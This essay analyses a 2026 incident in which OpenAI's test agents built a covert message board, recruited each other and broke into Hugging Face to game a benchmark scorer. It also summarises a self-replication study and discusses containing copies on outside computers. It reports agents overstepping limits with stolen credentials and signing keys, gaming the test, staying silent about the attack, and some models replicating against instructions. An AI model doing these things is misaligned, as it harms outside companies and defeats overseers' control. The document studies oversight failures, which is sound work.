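In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI's researchers launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel from 7 July, each in a separate sandbox (a closed test environment). The sandboxes shared a store of software packages, and the agents discovered they could leave messages there for one another.

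The most detailed account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

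Most of the agents wanted to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these account for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents hoped Hugging Face's private data would reveal how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could trick it.

METR's evidence is unusually extensive, with about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. But the investigators had six days on site and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than METR's classification of the agents' motives.

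The group grew by recruitment. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours 76 had. More joined as researchers launched further batches. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. A limit on spawning would not have slowed this, because the agents recruited others that were already running.

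The incident also shows what agents may do when they are about to expire. Each had a fixed budget for its run, which worked much like an expiry date. The board's founder, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left were recruited by others for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, such as deliberately crashing the program they were supposed to attack. The project continued after individual runs expired, and some agents had less to lose because their runs were about to end.

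### Did the agents share a parent?

The right probably could not have contained the group of agents that METR and OpenAI describe, because no single agent seems to have created the others. Neither organization identifies a parent agent. METR describes researchers launching the agents as parallel runs, and OpenAI describes agents on "independent tasks" that communicated through an improvised channel instead of the company's official tool for agents that work together. These accounts suggest that each run began with its own root agent. Some may have started helpers, but that would not have given the group a common ancestor.

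No agent's lineage right would therefore have covered the whole group. At most, each root could have stopped its own helpers. Under the any-ancestor rule, PHASEONE10841's successor would have had no right over the agents it directed, because it hadn't started them. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to the successor's instructions. Those instructions also formed a tree, but a record of which agent started which would not show it.

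A single root agent above all the runs would have had the right to stop them but might not have used it. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting people to the misconduct and found between three and six, none of which did so. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". A root running on the same model and reading the same board could have reasoned the same way.

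One exchange was a small sign that agents can restrain each other. An agent asked the board for consent to use a stolen email account to ask a researcher for access to data. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first dropped it. But the second agent's restraint was very selective, because it had itself found the stolen credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

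### How the agents were stopped

Several events ended parts of the activity, and the cause of the largest one is unknown.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents are exchanging messages. On-call staff advise that stopping the run isn't required. |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI takes the package store offline after an outage and replaces it, which erases the messages. |
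| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents build a new message board. |
| 12 July, about 01:30 UTC | Many agents stop at the same moment. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents. |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | An alert reports unusual activity inside OpenAI. |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI has blocked all new launches of the test. |
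| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the research model's family. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model. |

METR believes that an outside process probably killed the agents that stopped on 12 July, because so many stopped together and none had mentioned that its budget was about to run out. The agents that stopped included all 11 that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Most of the agents on the board had therefore stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack.

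Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between an alert and the first stops. During that time, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own machines and created an administrator account. Working out what the alert meant seems to have taken up much of that time, so a faster stop mechanism, such as Control Room, would have shortened the delay only partly.

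In the birth-death model, a population that dies out never returns. But after OpenAI erased the first board, its researchers launched new agents on a model that had learned to use such boards during training, and the agents built another within about a day. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to create new administrator credentials. These agents didn't descend from the earlier ones, so shutting down the earlier agents' lineage would not have stopped them. OpenAI had to remove the material left behind as well as the agents.

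Agents that survive a shutdown aren't a random sample. For example, a version of the model was found on 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown. OpenAI says it had little traffic, which may be why the first search missed it.

OpenAI plans tools that will stop work by type of workload, agent or test. This suits the incident better than stopping agents by ancestry, because the agents involved had the test in common but probably no ancestor. OpenAI is also developing a way to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't respond to an alert. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked that claim.

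### Tests of self-replication

The agents at Hugging Face didn't need to replicate themselves, because researchers had already started so many. Self-replication means an agent starts a complete working copy of itself. Earlier tests such as RepliBench measured whether models could do this. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also measured whether models made more copies than they needed.

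They tested 21 models, with ten trials of each model in each setting. In one setting, an agent had to keep an online service fast as demand rose. The instructions didn't mention replication, but starting more copies was a reasonable solution, and the agent had access to the computers it needed. The results for five of the models show how far apart the two measures can be:

| Model | Trials in which it replicated | Trials with more copies than needed | Total copies in ten trials |
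|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 100% | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 70% | 0% | 11 |

A high success rate is not alarming by itself, since replication was part of a good solution. The 10% figure understates the concern about GPT-4o, which made too many copies in only one trial but produced almost twice as many in total as Claude Sonnet 4. That trial probably accounts for much of the difference. An operator who looked only at how often a model makes more copies than it needs would miss how many it makes in those rare cases.

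Ten trials are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that never made too many copies in ten trials could still do so up to about 26% of the time, at the usual 95% confidence level. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test with an instruction not to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90% to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial, and one version of Qwen3-32b did so in 90%. Because some models ignored the instruction, an operator who wants to limit copies should have the harness enforce the limit.

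All this happened on a test cluster the researchers controlled. The agents didn't have to break into a computer, pay for one or avoid detection. The cluster's own software started the copies, so an operator could have listed and removed them. The study provides good evidence about excessive spawning, which a lineage right is well suited to control, but little about escape.

The Hugging Face incident is closer to escape under real conditions, though it wasn't self-replication. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and used a customer's environment at Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base. OpenAI didn't report any agent copying a model's weights to those machines. The agents still depended on models that OpenAI was running, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting those models down, which wouldn't have stopped a copy with its own weights.

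### Copies on outside computers

Suppose agent D copies itself to a computer that belongs to another company. D started the copy, so the copy's ancestors may still formally have the right to stop it. But the copy didn't start through the operator's harness, so the registry has no entry for it and would reject a request to stop it. Even an approved request would go to a harness that doesn't control the other computer. If the copy starts children, nobody records those either.

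An operator who finds the copy could correct the record by hand, but this would not give B or A any power over the other company's machine. The right is a permission from one operator, and other owners have no reason to honour it. If B broke in to stop the copy, that would be a second intrusion, and the company might not be able to tell it from the first.

Reid and colleagues describe the same boundary in their framework for multi-agent systems. An organisation that governs every agent in a system can act on all of them without outside help. When agents operate across the open internet, there is no central authority, and control depends increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues include replicating agent populations among the system-level failures that can emerge.

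If a copy is outside the registry's reach, people can still cut off the credentials, network connections, model access and computing power it needs to run and act.

Credentials are often the quickest thing to withdraw. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials on 13 July, some agents assumed the service was down and waited, and one told the board that its access had ended. But cancelling a credential achieves little if the agent can make another. The agents that found the signing key on 19 July could keep creating new administrator credentials, so OpenAI had to replace the key as well.

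Network controls limit what an agent can reach. After the incident, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes, which it could do because it ran the network. If a copy is running elsewhere, each company it contacts has to block it separately, and the copy can switch to another address or route its traffic through a third party, as the agents did with the environment at Modal.

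Access to a model matters most if the copy is only a harness that sends requests to a provider. The provider can close the account, but the copy may come back with a stolen one, so the provider has to recognise the copy by its behaviour as well as its name. If the copy has its own weights, no provider can cut it off, so it is important to secure weights in advance. OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations, but only after the attack. If a model is openly published, no one needs to steal the weights, because anyone can download them.

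Computing power is then the main remaining limit. A large model needs expensive processors, which somebody has to own. The owner can switch the copy off without knowing its ancestry, but first has to discover that it is there.

At Hugging Face, finding out whose agents were responsible took longer than the attack. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident only on 20 July, when they compared stolen credentials. By then, Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in their evidence.
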